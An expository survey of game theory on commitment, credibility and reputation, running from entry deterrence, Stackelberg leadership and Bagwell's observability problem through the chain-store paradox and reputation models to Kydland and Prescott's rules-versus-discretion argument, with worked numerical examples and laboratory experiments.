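The umbrella's owner could minimize each column of her costs separately for the same reason. Mailath and colleagues use strategic independence to define information sets and subgames without a tree. They then construct counterparts of subgame perfection, sequential equilibrium and *forward induction* within the reduced normal form. Forward induction means interpreting a player's past moves as steps in a sensible plan.

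This answers much of the objection, but it does not help someone who worries about her own slips, because the reduced table does not show whether she takes her 1 early or late. The table also seems a poor guide to what real people do. Sadanand and Tsakas ran a second version of the horse in which Cleo moved first and the others could not see her choice. The table was the same, but the order of moves affected how people played. Some people playing Ana and Bo guessed that Cleo had chosen red and took advantage of it, leaving her with nothing. Kohlberg and Mertens were writing about ideally rational players, so this does not refute them.

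### Instructions for a point one has ruled out

Suppose Ana can end a game at once or pass to Bo, who can end it or pass back to her for a final choice. Even if her strategy is to end the game at once, it must specify her final choice. Bo's decision would depend on the final choice he expects from her, and whether she should end the game depends on what he would do. Yet she could reach the final choice only by breaking her own plan. The reduced normal form omits this part of her strategy because it can't affect anyone's payoff if she ends the game at once.

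In 1991 Rubinstein asked what such an instruction can mean. It is hard to regard it as part of Ana's plan, because she never needs it if she follows the plan. He suggested that it describes what the other players believe she would do. Battigalli's reading is similar, except that it concerns the player's own expectations.

On Rubinstein's reading, Bo needs a reason for his belief about a player who has just done something she was not supposed to do. Selten's trembles provide one, because they treat Ana's pass as an accident, and the agent who makes the final choice is no more likely to slip because the first agent did. Bo can then expect a sensible final choice. But if he thinks Ana passed on purpose, he will ask what final choice could have made passing worthwhile, and he may expect a different one.

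## The threat to fight an entrant: credibility and commitment

A firm that threatens to fight any new competitor is saying what it would do in a situation it hopes will never arise. In Selten's standard example, a possible entrant decides whether to enter an incumbent firm's market. If it enters, the incumbent either shares the market or fights a ruinous price war.

| | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
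|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | 0 | 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares. In another, the incumbent's strategy is to fight and the entrant stays out. The entrant would get 0 instead of 1 by entering, and the incumbent can't improve on 5 by changing its strategy, since nobody enters. (A strategy of fighting at least half the time would also work, because entering would then be worth no more than 1.)

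Subgame perfection rules out the threat to fight. The incumbent's move after entry is a subgame in which sharing gives it 2 and fighting gives it 0, so it would share. An entrant that anticipates this will enter. Subgame perfection is enough here, without the trembling-hand refinement needed for Selten's horse, because the incumbent knows when it moves that entry has occurred.

Yet if something bound the incumbent to fight, and the entrant knew this, the entrant would stay out. The incumbent would earn 5 instead of 2 and would never have to fight. The policy of fighting is therefore ex ante optimal if the entrant can react to it, although sharing would be better after entry. The conflict disappears if the entrant doesn't react. For example, if it enters half the time whatever the incumbent plans, the incumbent earns an average of 3.5 by sharing and only 2.5 by fighting.

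### Ways to bind oneself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can often gain by giving up options. A general who burns the bridge behind his army makes its threat to stand and fight believable, because the army can no longer retreat.

Contracts with third parties can have the same effect. In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and $10,000 to everyone else. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Above that price he would gain less than $4,000 from the house, which would not cover the forfeit. The seller can therefore get no more than $16,000.

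Similarly, the incumbent could sign a contract to pay an outsider 3 if it shares the market. Sharing would then leave it with −1, so it would fight. But once an entrant had come in, the incumbent could offer the outsider 1 to cancel the contract. Both would gain, since the outsider gets nothing if the incumbent fights. An entrant who foresees this will stay out only if the contract is hard to cancel.

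Cutting off communication can also help a player commit. Suppose two parachutists have landed apart and neither wants to walk to the other. If one radios that he is waiting on a certain hill and that his receiver is broken, the other has to go to him, because she has no way to argue. Schelling also discussed handing the decision to an agent with different aims. As Huck and Müller (1998) summarize in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, he held that a commitment is useful only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably hears of it.

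An incumbent can deter competitors with a contract, without threatening a fight. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* give an example based on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton. A buyer values one unit of a good at 1, and the incumbent can make it for 1/2. An entrant's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a contract, the entrant makes the sale whenever its cost is below 1/2, which is half the time.

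The incumbent instead offers the buyer a price of 3/4, with a penalty of 1/2 for buying elsewhere. The entrant must now charge 1/4 or less to win the sale, so it enters only a quarter of the time. The buyer expects a gain of 1/4 with or without the contract, so it has no reason to refuse. The incumbent's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 5/16, partly because a very efficient entrant in effect pays the penalty for the buyer. Entrants with costs between 1/4 and 1/2 stay out, although they could make the good more cheaply than the incumbent.

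### Capacity that the firm has already paid for

Ordinary investment can also commit a firm to fighting. Suppose that fighting requires extra plant that costs 2.5 and has no other use, and that the payoff of 0 from fighting already includes this cost. If the incumbent builds the plant in advance, fighting still gives it 0, but sharing now gives it 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The incumbent would therefore fight, so the entrant stays out and the incumbent earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The plant must cost more than 2, or the incumbent would still prefer to share after entry. It must also cost less than 3, or the incumbent would do better to share the market without building it.

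Economists took decades to reach this argument, according to Bagwell and Wolinsky's *Game Theory and Industrial Organization* (2002). Early writers thought an incumbent could deter entry by charging a low price beforehand, but did not explain why it would keep the price low after entry. In 1977 Michael Spence replaced the low price with capacity, which is harder to undo, but he assumed that the incumbent would carry out a threat to use all of it. Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979) instead let the outcome after entry depend on what both firms would then want to do.

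In Dixit's model, the incumbent chooses its capacity, the entrant decides whether to enter, and both firms then choose their outputs. The incumbent can add capacity later but can't reduce it. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, each unit of capacity costs 3, and production has no other cost. The entrant also pays a fixed cost to enter. The incumbent can then make another unit at no extra cost if it has spare capacity, but otherwise must pay 3.

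| Incumbent's capacity | Its output after entry | Entrant's output | Entrant's profit before its fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 3 | 3 | 9.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.41 |
| 5 or more | 5 | 2 | 4.00 |

A monopolist that faced no threat of entry would build 4.5 units of capacity. If the entrant's fixed cost is above 5.06, that capacity is enough to keep it out. If the fixed cost is 4.41, the incumbent can build 4.8 units, and the entrant would then make no profit by entering. The extra capacity lowers the incumbent's own profit only from 20.25 to 20.16.

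If the fixed cost is 3, no amount of capacity will deter the entrant. A capacity of 6 would do so if the incumbent used all of it, because the entrant would earn only 2.25 before its fixed cost. But after entry, the incumbent would produce only 5 units, since the sixth would lower the price too much, so a threat to produce more is not credible. The entrant would earn 4 before its fixed cost, so it enters.

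In *Forward induction and entry deterrence*, Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007) say there is little evidence that real incumbents invest in capacity to keep competitors out. They tested a simpler version of the idea with 36 students in Barcelona, who played 25 rounds in changing pairs and roles. The incumbent first decided whether to sink half of a fixed cost. Both players then decided at the same time whether to compete. A player who competed alone got 120, but if both competed, each got nothing. A player who stayed out got 60, or 30 if they were an incumbent who had sunk the money.

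Paying a nonrefundable sum in advance does not force the incumbent to compete, but an incumbent who meant to stay out would have little reason to do it. Incumbents who paid in advance had the market to themselves 88% of the time, compared with 56% for those who did not. The advance payment seems to have helped, but many players apparently expected the incumbent to win even without it.

### The firm that moves first

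Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 duopoly was perhaps the first formal model of commitment, according to *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024). One firm, the leader, fixes its output, and the follower sees this before choosing its own. Suppose the price is again 12 minus total output, but production is free.

If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16, which is called the *Cournot* outcome. If firm 1 chooses first and makes q units, firm 2's best reply is (12 − q)/2. Firm 1 then earns q(12 − q)/2, which is largest at q = 6. Firm 2 makes 3 units, the price is 3, and firm 1 earns 18 while firm 2 earns 9.

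As in the earlier duopoly with a published rule, the firm that commits would later prefer to produce less. With firm 2 producing 3, the leader could earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5, so its advantage depends on being unable to make that cut.

Being able to add to its first move does the leader no harm here, because the leader already produces more than it would like. This ability matters when the first mover gains by doing little. For example, the first person to contribute to a joint fund may give a small amount so that the second will give more. Romano and Yildirim (2005) observe that if the first person can contribute again, the advantage disappears and the outcome is the same as if both had contributed at the same time.

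### A follower who may misread the move

The follower must also know what the leader did. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of error destroys the leader's advantage. His example, as Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets it out, has these payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower yields | Follower holds |
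|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and the follower move at the same time, the leader holds, because holding earns it 1 more than expanding whatever the follower does. The follower then holds too, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, it yields if the leader expands and holds if the leader holds. The leader therefore expands and gets 5.

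Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. The leader can't be certain to expand in equilibrium, because the follower would then dismiss any report of "hold" as a mistake and always yield, and the leader could get 6 by holding instead. If the leader is certain to hold, the follower ignores the reports and holds as well, and neither gains by changing. This is the only equilibrium without randomizing, and it remains the only one however small the chance of error, as long as it isn't zero.

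van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. Suppose the leader expands 99% of the time. Then a report of "hold" is equally likely to be true (0.01 × 0.99) or false (0.99 × 0.01). The follower loses 1 if it yields to a leader that held, or if it holds against one that expanded, so after this report it is indifferent. Let it yield whenever the report is "expand", and with probability y when the report is "hold". The leader's expected payoffs are

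Expand: 3 + 2(0.99 + 0.01y)

Hold: 4 + 2(0.01 + 0.99y)

These are equal, at about 4.99, when y = 0.49. The leader keeps nearly all of its advantage because it holds just often enough for the follower to take the reports seriously. In a third equilibrium, the leader expands only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. Turocy found that an equilibrium with a high chance of expansion exists if the reports are right at least three-quarters of the time.

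*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the reply to games with many leaders and followers. Except for special payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without observation errors is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with rare errors.

This rebuts the claim that the advantage must disappear, but it doesn't settle which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two theories of equilibrium selection to argue for the equilibrium that favors the leader. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) studied what populations of players would end up doing if they gradually adopted strategies that had done well. Most of the processes they studied could lead to the outcome with no advantage, and some led only to that outcome. In one family of processes with rare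 random changes of strategy, an error rate of 1% is enough to eliminate the advantage in the long run if the population is larger than 100. A mixed equilibrium is fragile in such processes because the leader does equally well whether it expands or holds.

A leader who can commit to the odds of each move does even better than one who commits to a single move. If the follower knows that the leader will expand just over half the time, but not what it will do this time, the follower still yields, and the leader averages almost 5.5. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved that a leader who commits to odds never does worse than in an equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves. The model assumes that the follower knows the odds. This is reasonable when an attacker can watch a guard's patrols for weeks, which is the usual reason for using the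 model in security planning, as Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*.

Another obstacle is the cost of observing the leader's move. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games the leader's advantage disappears if the follower must pay even a small cost to look. A follower who can predict the leader's move won't pay to see it, and a leader whom nobody is watching has no reason to make the move that would secure the advantage. The result depends on what the follower can buy. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, let the follower choose how precise a signal to pay for and found an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

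A leader may also be able to commit only roughly, for example to "between 5 and 7 units". Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Commitment*, found that if the leader's options divide the possible outputs into separate ranges, its profit falls between the Cournot and Stackelberg levels. With other sets of options, the leader can earn less than if it could not commit at all.

### Testing Bagwell's claim

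Huck and Müller had students in Berlin play, for money, a game with the same structure as Bagwell's. Each leader wrote a move on a sticker and put it inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the report on the outside would be true. The follower read the report, chose a move, and only then opened the envelope. No student played the same opponent twice.

| Chance of a false report | Leaders who expanded in the first round | Leaders who expanded in the last round |
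|---|---|---|
| None, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

At first, the 10% error rate discouraged leaders, as Bagwell's argument suggests. But the leaders learned that followers nearly always believed the reports. Followers who read "expand" held only 7.5% of the time, whereas in the equilibrium with no advantage they would hold every time.

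Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have reached van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. The leaders' choices fit it well, but the followers' choices fit it less well. In the equilibrium, followers respond to a report of "hold" by holding 51% of the time when the error rate is 1%, and 62.5% of the time when it is 10%. In the experiment, they did so more than three-quarters of the time over all the rounds. They seem to have taken the reports at face value, which protects the leader's advantage without careful randomizing.

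### When both sides can commit

The entrant may be able to bind itself too, for example by signing for a factory it can't resell. If it commits first, the incumbent gains nothing by committing to fight and shares the market. If the incumbent commits first, the entrant stays out. If both commit at once, without knowing what the other is doing, they end up in the price war and earn nothing. Two firms that both try to be the Stackelberg leader also earn nothing, since outputs of 6 and 6 bring the price down to zero.

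The economists Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky let each duopolist either fix its output early or wait and see what the other had done. Their model has three equilibria in which neither firm randomizes. Either firm can lead while the other waits, or both can move early and produce the Cournot outputs. The opportunity to commit therefore does not determine which firm gets the advantage.

Sometimes both sides commit and both lose. In a trade model that Bagwell and Wolinsky take from James Brander and Barbara Spencer, two firms in different countries export to a third. Before the firms choose their outputs, each government can subsidize its own firm, which makes a larger output believable. With the demand and free production of the Stackelberg example, each country's profit after deducting the cost of the subsidy is:

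| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 16 | 16 |
| Only country 1 subsidizes, at its best rate of 3 per unit | 18 | 9 |
| Both subsidize, at the equilibrium rate of 2.4 per unit | 11.52 | 11.52 |

If only one government subsidizes its exporter, its country earns exactly the Stackelberg leader's profit. But when both do, each country earns less than it would if neither could commit. The result reverses if the firms compete by setting prices for slightly different products. A firm raises its price when its rival does, so each government taxes its exporter to keep that firm's price up, and both countries gain. Bagwell and Wolinsky note that some economists therefore doubt that such models can guide trade policy.

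Brandts and colleagues also tested a game in which both players could sink half the fixed cost in advance, the incumbent first and the entrant after seeing its choice. In theory, the entrant should win, because paying when it could have safely stayed out shows that it means to compete. An incumbent who paid earlier may have been hoping that the entrant would stay out. The 72 players mostly did not behave as the theory predicts. The incumbent had the market to itself in 45% of rounds and the entrant in 15%, while in 27% both competed and got nothing. An entrant who was the only one to pay in advance won the market 44% of the time, compared with 69% for an incumbent who did the same.

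## The chain store: reputation in place of commitment

An incumbent that cannot commit to fighting an entrant may still want to fight if other possible entrants are watching. Selten examined this idea in 1978 with a chain store that has branches in twenty towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and each knows all earlier moves. The payoffs in each town are those of the single-market game. If the competitor stays out, the store gets 5 and the competitor gets 1. If the competitor enters, each gets 2 if the store shares the market and 0 if it fights. The store wants to maximize its total payoff across the twenty towns.

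Fighting the first few entrants looks like a good investment. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, imagines that the store fights in the first seven towns and earns nothing there. If this scares off the next nine competitors, the store makes 45 from those nine towns, which is already more than the 40 it would get by sharing the market in all twenty.

### From the last town to the first

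In town 20, the store has no later competitors to deter, so the competitor enters and the store shares, as in the single market. In town 19, fighting would lower the store's payoff by 2 and could not change what happens in town 20, so the store shares there too, and the competitor enters. The same reasoning applies to town 18 and every earlier town. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the store always shares.

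The argument holds whatever the store has done before. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a competitor who had watched the store fight every previous entrant would still expect it to share. Wolitzky (2024) asks in *Lecture 9* what the 101st of a thousand competitors should do if the store has fought the first hundred, contrary to the prediction each time.

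Selten called this the *chain-store paradox*. He found no mistake in the induction, but said that if he were playing as the store he would follow "deterrence theory", fighting early entrants and sharing only near the end. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes his remark that mathematically trained people see that the induction is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". He attributed this to the limits of human rationality, arguing that people make decisions at several levels and that someone who has worked out the rational solution may still act on a different level.

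Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, attributed the paradox to the assumption that players can be certain of each other's later moves. If people sometimes make the worse choice, especially when they lose little by it, the last competitor sees some risk in entering. The store then has a little less to lose by fighting in town 19, so a fight there becomes somewhat more likely. These effects can grow as the reasoning moves back through the towns, until the early competitors prefer to stay out. Rosenthal did not derive the probabilities from the game but left each player to judge them.

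### A doubt of one in a thousand

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, derived similar behavior from the competitors' small doubt about the store's type. A *weak* store has Selten's payoffs, while a *tough* store does better by fighting an entrant than by sharing the market. The store knows its own type, and the competitors assign a small probability p to its being tough.

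As in the single market, a competitor stays out if a fight is more than 50% likely. In the last town, only a tough store would fight, so the competitor stays out if p is above 1/2.

Now suppose that two towns are left and p is below 1/2. A weak store might fight in the first to look tough in the second. But it can't be certain to fight, because the last competitor would then learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the store would have fought for no benefit. It can't be certain to share either, because a fight would then prove that the store was tough, and a weak store could give up 2 by fighting and gain 3 when the last competitor stayed out.

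The weak store therefore randomizes, fighting just often enough that a fight raises p to 1/2 and leaves the last competitor undecided. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is p divided by the total chance of a fight. So the chance of a fight must be 2p, which is more than 50% if p is above 1/4. With three towns left, a fight must raise the belief to 1/4, so the chance of a fight is 4p, and the competitor stays out if p is above 1/8. Each extra town halves the belief needed to deter entry, so with n towns left it is (1/2)ⁿ.

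Suppose p is 1 in 1,000. Since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1 in 1,024, competitors stay out while ten or more towns remain.

| Towns left, including this one | Chance that the store would fight an entrant | The competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | 100% | Stays out |
| 10 | 51.2% | Stays out |
| 9 | 25.6% | Enters |

In Selten's chain, the first eleven competitors stay out and the twelfth enters. A weak store earns 55 in the first eleven towns. It expects 18 from the other nine, the same as if it shared them all. Its expected total is 73, compared with 40 if everyone knows it is weak and 100 if it could commit to fighting.

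Competitors learn nothing about the store in the first eleven towns, because it never has to respond. If it shares in town 12, it reveals that it is weak, since a tough store never shares. Selten's induction then applies, and the store also shares in the last eight towns. If it fights in town 12, p rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 256. The competitor in town 13 is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and in equilibrium it stays out two-thirds of the time. This makes the weak store willing to randomize in town 12, because fighting costs it 2 and gives it a two-thirds chance of an extra 3.

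The incumbent in the single-market game would regret its plan to fight as soon as someone entered, but a weak chain store that unexpectedly faced an entrant in town 1 would want to carry out its plan. Sharing would save it 2 in that town but invite entry in the next ten, where it would lose 3 each time. Its policy is therefore time-consistent, although nothing binds the store to it. This requires the store to care enough about future profits. By Kreps and Wilson's formulas, a weak store would share with the first entrant if it valued each town's profit at less than 40% of the same profit one town earlier.

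The equilibrium also depends on how competitors interpret a fight. Suppose there are two towns and the store is tough with probability 2/3. In another sequential equilibrium, even a tough store shares in the first town, because the last competitor would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson consider such beliefs implausible. They prove that if fighting never makes the store look weaker, play follows the pattern described above, except for ties at particular values of p.

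### Which doubt?

Milgrom and Roberts, who began their work independently, assume that fighting always costs the store more than sharing, but that the store's competitors suspect it may be following a fixed rule, either "always fight" or "always share". The result is much the same. As these suspicions shrink towards zero, a fight can still deter entry, but the probability of a fight also approaches zero.

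They trace the paradox to the assumption that it is common knowledge that the store prefers sharing the market to fighting. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with noticing that reputation can work even if every competitor knows that the store is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Each competitor then expects the store to fight to protect its reputation with the others. This seems a good reason to doubt that the backward induction applies to real firms, which rarely have common knowledge of each other's profits.

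But it also means that a modeler can change the prediction by changing a very small doubt in the competitors' minds. If they suspect only that the store might always share, the paradox remains. Wolitzky describes a 1986 result by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin about long, finitely repeated games with simultaneous moves. For any achievable average payoffs that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the single game, a modeler can choose a strange strategy for each player so that a small chance of their following those strategies supports these payoffs. Kreps and Wilson suspected as much. They wrote that the analysis would then depend on how the modeler chooses the initial doubt, and that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this".

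Trockel tried to explain deterrence without assuming any doubt about payoffs. In his version, the store chooses its response in each town before it knows whether the competitor has entered. He argues that this is the same decision, since the response matters only if the competitor enters. But the competitor now moves without knowing what the store has chosen, so after seven fights it can reasonably believe that the store has chosen to fight again. Deterrence then becomes a sequential equilibrium, but it is not trembling-hand perfect in Selten's sense. If the last competitor sometimes entered by mistake, the store would do better to choose in advance to share the market in that town, and the backward induction would start again from there.

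### What a patient player can be sure of

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a result that depends much less on the exact form of the opponents' doubt. A long-lived player faces an endless series of opponents who each play once. Its *commitment payoff* is what it would get by publicly binding itself to its best single action, as a Stackelberg leader does. For the chain store, that action is to fight, which yields 5 per town. If the opponents assign any positive probability, however small, to the long-lived player being a type that always takes this action, then in every Nash equilibrium its average payoff is above a bound that approaches the commitment payoff as it becomes more patient.

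Wolitzky's lecture gives a short proof for the case in which opponents see every past action. Applied to the chain store, the proof starts with a weak store that fights every entrant. A competitor enters only if it thinks a fight is at most 50% likely. When the store then fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that it is the kind that always fights. A probability of 1 in 1,000 can double at most nine times without exceeding 1, so at most nine competitors enter, and the store earns 5 from each of the others.

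At worst, the nine come first. Let δ be the *discount factor*, the value of the next town's profit relative to the same profit now. If the store fights every entrant, its average payoff is at least 5δ⁹, which is 4.57 if δ is 0.99 and 4.96 if δ is 0.999. Since the store could choose to do this, it must earn at least as much in any equilibrium.

The proof does not require solving for the equilibrium, so it allows the competitors to have many other suspicions about the store. The competitors only have to expect a fight, even if they are not convinced that the store is tough.

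Levine and Fudenberg note that the bound needs adjusting when the players do not move simultaneously, because opponents may not see what the player would have done. This does not hurt the chain store, because a competitor who stays out does not see how the store would respond, but has done what the store wants. A new restaurant without customers is worse off, because it cannot show anyone how good its food is.

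The bound is most useful in endlessly repeated games, which usually have a great many equilibria. In an example from Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, a firm chooses whether to make an effort, and each customer chooses an expensive or a cheap product without seeing that choice. The firm's payoffs are:

| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes an effort | 2 | 0 |
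| Firm makes no effort | 3 | 1 |

Customers want the expensive product only if the firm makes an effort. If they are sure of the firm's type and can see what it did for earlier customers, a patient firm's average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 1 to 2. If they think there is even a slight chance that the firm always makes an effort, a patient firm gets nearly 2.

### Reputations that wear out

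Suppose instead that customers see only the result of past effort. For example, a restaurant's meals are good 90% of the time if the cook makes an effort and 50% of the time otherwise. If customers know the restaurant's type, its best equilibrium payoff is 1.75 by Mailath's formula. Customers must sometimes respond to bad meals by buying the cheap option, or the cook would have no reason to make an effort, and some of those meals are bad only by chance. If there is a small chance that the cook always makes an effort, a patient restaurant can still be sure of a payoff of nearly 2.

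However, Martin Cripps, Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that such a reputation is temporary. Once customers are nearly certain that the cook always makes an effort, they will blame one bad meal on bad luck. The cook can then slack off occasionally with almost no damage to the reputation. But over the years this produces more bad meals than luck would explain, and customers learn that the cook doesn't always make an effort.

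The two results are compatible because they concern different periods. No matter how patient the restaurant is, its average payoff depends mostly on a long but limited early period, and its reputation may fail after that.

Yet some old firms do have good reputations. Wolitzky describes two explanations. If there is always a small chance that the restaurant has changed hands, customers can never be sure who is running it, so it always has a reputation to build. Alternatively, customers may see only recent history. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, a firm that has behaved well throughout the history customers can see immediately takes advantage of them, then slowly rebuilds their trust before doing so again.

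### Two sides with reputations to protect

The chain store's opponents each play once, so none of them has a reason to build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson also studied a single competitor that can enter repeatedly and may itself be tough, meaning that it would rather enter and fight than stay out. In this version, each firm fights in the hope that the other will give in first. If both are weak, each gives up with a small probability in each round and otherwise keeps fighting.

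With many small rounds and Selten's payoffs, their formulas imply that a store that is tough with probability 1 in 1,000 is evenly matched with a competitor that is tough with probability 1 in 100. The competitor needs the higher probability because the store has more to gain from winning, so a smaller chance that the competitor will surrender is enough to keep the store fighting. When the two are evenly matched, a weak firm on either side expects no more from the contest than from giving in at once, because the expected loss from fighting cancels the expected gain from winning. If the competitor were tough with probability only 1 in 200, a weak competitor would give up at the start about half the time.

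Reputation can fail even when both sides want the same thing. Suppose two equally patient players each choose A or B in every round, and each gets 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other will always choose B. Cripps and Jonathan Thomas proved in 1997 that this game has equilibria in which both players' average payoffs are close to 0. When both players are more patient, each is willing to choose B for longer to persuade the other, but each also needs more persuading.

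A long-lived opponent may also suspect that she will behave well only until it starts to cooperate, and then punish it. Her good behavior cannot disprove this, however long it lasts, because the opponent has not yet cooperated. Random errors in what the players see can help, although they wear down the restaurant's reputation. With enough errors, the opponent sees how she responds to every kind of event, including apparent cooperation.

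### Price wars and laboratory games

Milgrom and Roberts mention several real cases that fit the theory. Government studies in the United States and Britain found that shipping companies had used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, though Milgrom and Roberts admit it is hard to tell whether the companies did this to scare off later entrants. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, the makers of Maxwell House responded with fierce price wars, which may have helped keep Folger's out of New York City.

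Experimenters can control what players know about each other. In a lending game that Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt ran in 1988, a borrower dealt with a series of lenders who did not know whether the borrower preferred to repay. Experienced borrowers who would gain by cheating often repaid early loans and defaulted later, roughly as the theory predicts. However, the players acted as if honest borrowers were more common than they were. In 1994 Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin tested the chain-store game and found that experienced players in the role of a weak store often fought early entrants.

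## Flood plains, patents and capital taxes: Kydland and Prescott's argument

A government, like a chain store facing its next competitor, has to consider what others believe it will do. Millions of people save, build and invent based on those beliefs, long before the government decides how to treat the results. Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper showed that a planner can therefore fail to reach the best outcome even if it shares its citizens' aims, knows how the economy works, and takes the best available action at every date.

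Kydland and Prescott argued against using *optimal control theory*, a mathematical method for steering a system over time, to plan economic policy, as many economists wanted to do. The method suits a system such as a rocket, whose next state depends only on its present state and on what the controller has done so far. An economy is different because a firm's investment today also depends on the tax it expects tomorrow.

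### The term that discretion leaves out

Suppose there are two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and people make decisions x₁ and x₂. Society's welfare is S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂), and people respond to policy as follows:

x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂)

The early decision x₁ depends on the later policy π₂ because people foresee it, much as the contents of the closed box in Newcomb's problem depend on a prediction of the player's choice.

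A government with discretion chooses π₂ when x₁ is already in the past. It adjusts π₂ until a further small change would bring no benefit:

∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ = 0

The first term is the direct effect of the policy, and the second is its effect through what people do in period 2. A government that could bind itself to π₂ at the outset would use a longer condition:

∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

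The condition for discretionary policy omits the last term. The first factor in that term, ∂X₁/∂π₂, is how the expected policy affects people's early decisions. The second factor, in brackets, is the value to society of a change in those decisions, including any effect on later ones. The two conditions are the same only if one of these factors is zero.

Stokey's *“Rules vs. Discretion” After Twenty-Five Years* (2003) describes the same two requirements in words. People's present choices must depend on the policy they anticipate, and those choices must affect others. If the choices affected only the people making them, those people would already have weighed all the consequences of x₁, so society would gain nothing from nudging it.

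*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) points out that nobody's tastes change in this model, unlike in Strotz's work. At each date the government considers all the future effects of its decision, but it ignores how people's expectations of that decision affected their earlier choices. Kydland and Prescott point out that nothing induces later policymakers to take this effect into account. Their argument for rules also differs from Milton Friedman's 1948 argument, which relied on policymakers' ignorance of how strongly and how soon their actions would work.

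### Flood plains and patents

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to live. If people expected no flood protection, they would not live there. But they know that the government will build dams and levees once there are enough houses, so they build the houses.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that each of 100 families values living on the plain at 1 more than living elsewhere. Without a levee, each would expect to lose 3 to floods. A levee would prevent these losses and cost taxpayers 200. Once all the families have moved in, the levee saves 300, so the government should build it. Each family then gains 1, but society as a whole has spent 200 to provide benefits of 100. If the government could commit to building no levee, the families would stay away and nobody would lose anything. (A levee for fewer than 67 families would not be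 worth its cost, so each family must also expect the others to come.)

Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem. Such a law would control x₁ directly, so people's expectations of what the government will do about floods would no longer matter.

People do build more where levees protect the land. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, estimate that new levees in the United States raised the rate of residential development by more than 50% compared with unprotected areas, an effect that faded but lasted for decades. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use data. They also found that building sped up behind levees, and that regulation and legislation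 may have gradually reversed the effect. But these studies measure building after a levee exists. They do not show how often people build before there is one, as the families in Kydland and Prescott's example do.

Hardly anyone favors discretion in patent policy. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. Suppose free copying would be worth 100 to consumers, while a permanent patent would be worth 50 to the inventor and 25 to consumers. Cancelling the patent raises the total benefit by 25. But if the invention costs 30 to develop, an inventor who expects the cancellation will not develop it.

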